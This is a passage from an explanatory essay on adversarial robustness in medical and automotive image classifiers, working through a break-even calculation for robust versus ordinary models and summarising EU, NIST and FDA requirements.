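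The absence of known cases is weaker evidence in medicine than it would be for a crime with obvious victims, because a fraudster who adds an imperceptible perturbation to a borderline scan may never be discovered. Attackers can search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers attackers who make random changes and keep the most effective, which is the same search as with gradients but chooses candidates less efficiently.

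The better reply is that engineers can use a worst-case search to find faults that random tests would almost never reveal, whether or not any criminal would use the same method. For example, the team that found the stereo fault was looking for attacks, but an ordinary fence can cause the same error. However, the team found it by studying how stereo cameras work, using patterns that occur in the real world. A search limited to changes of 8/255 per pixel would not have included a checkerboard on the back of a car.

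Both sides can therefore be right about different uses of the same test. When a network fails a norm-bounded attack, an engineer learns that its decisions depend on details that should not affect them. But the failure rate does not estimate how often attackers will succeed on the road. That requires testing the whole system, including its tracking, sensors and human supervision, against attacks that a plausible attacker could carry out. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) similarly criticizes research for usually attacking isolated models, when real attackers face complete systems that they cannot see inside.

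### How many attacks justify a robust model?

The frequency of attacks matters because robust models usually make more mistakes than ordinary models on clean inputs. Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack, while a robust model's accuracies are 89% and 65%. These figures are illustrative, but gaps of this size are realistic.

Let q be the share of inputs that someone attacks. The error rates are

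- ordinary model: 5% · (1 − q) + 100% · q
- robust model: 11% · (1 − q) + 35% · q

The robust model makes 6 more errors per 100 clean images and 65 fewer per 100 attacked ones. If q is the fraction of images that are attacked, the two models make equally many errors when 6 · (1 − q) = 65 · q, which gives q = 6/71, or about 8.5%.

On 10,000 images with no attacks, the ordinary model makes 500 errors and the robust one makes 1,100. If someone attacks 1% of the images, the totals are 595 and 1,124. At 10%, they are 1,450 and 1,340. The robust model makes fewer errors only when more than about one image in twelve is attacked, a rate few hospitals or car makers would expect.

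But errors do not all cost the same. If an error caused by an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the threshold becomes

q = 6 / (6 + 65k).

| Cost of an error under attack, relative to an ordinary error | Share of attacked inputs at which the models break even |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 48% |
| Equal | 8.5% |
| 10 times | 0.9% |
| 100 times | 0.09% |
| 1,000 times | 0.009% |

The first row might describe an insurer's classifier, if an attack leads to a wrongful payment while an ordinary error leaves a cancer untreated. The robust model would be the worse choice unless attackers altered about half of all images. The lower rows might describe a car in which ordinary errors briefly display the wrong speed limit, while an attacker could cause a collision. At k = 100, one attack in 1,000 inputs would be enough to justify the robust model.

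The calculation depends heavily on the 65%. A stronger attack might lower this figure to 30%, which would raise the break-even threshold from 8.5% to 16.7%. If stickers fool the robust model as often as the ordinary one, the robust model has no advantage on the road to offset its extra errors.

The share of inputs that are attacked can change. Attackers may give up if a model is hard to fool, or move to a more vulnerable one. A hospital can reduce the share by checking hashes, which does not affect clean accuracy. It may then have less reason to accept a less accurate model. Attacks can also concentrate in one place. A single altered sign could affect every car that passes it, even if the share of attacked inputs across the country is tiny.

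### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The article also covers errors and faults that arise without an attacker, so robustness to attack alone would not satisfy it. It sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy.

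Legislators amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cars come under separate vehicle-approval law, so Article 15 does not bind their makers directly. However, the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

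In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2), a voluntary reference that defines the types of attack and discusses countermeasures. It identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences that have best withstood attacks on a finished model's inputs, and describes their drawbacks.

The FDA treats adversarial robustness as part of medical device cybersecurity. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software says manufacturers should consider threats including model evasion, in which someone crafts inputs to cause a wrong classification. It recommends that manufacturers explain their security controls when they apply to market a device. Like Article 15, the guidance doesn't specify an acceptable level of accuracy under attack, so manufacturers have to define a plausible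 attacker and justify their choice of tests.
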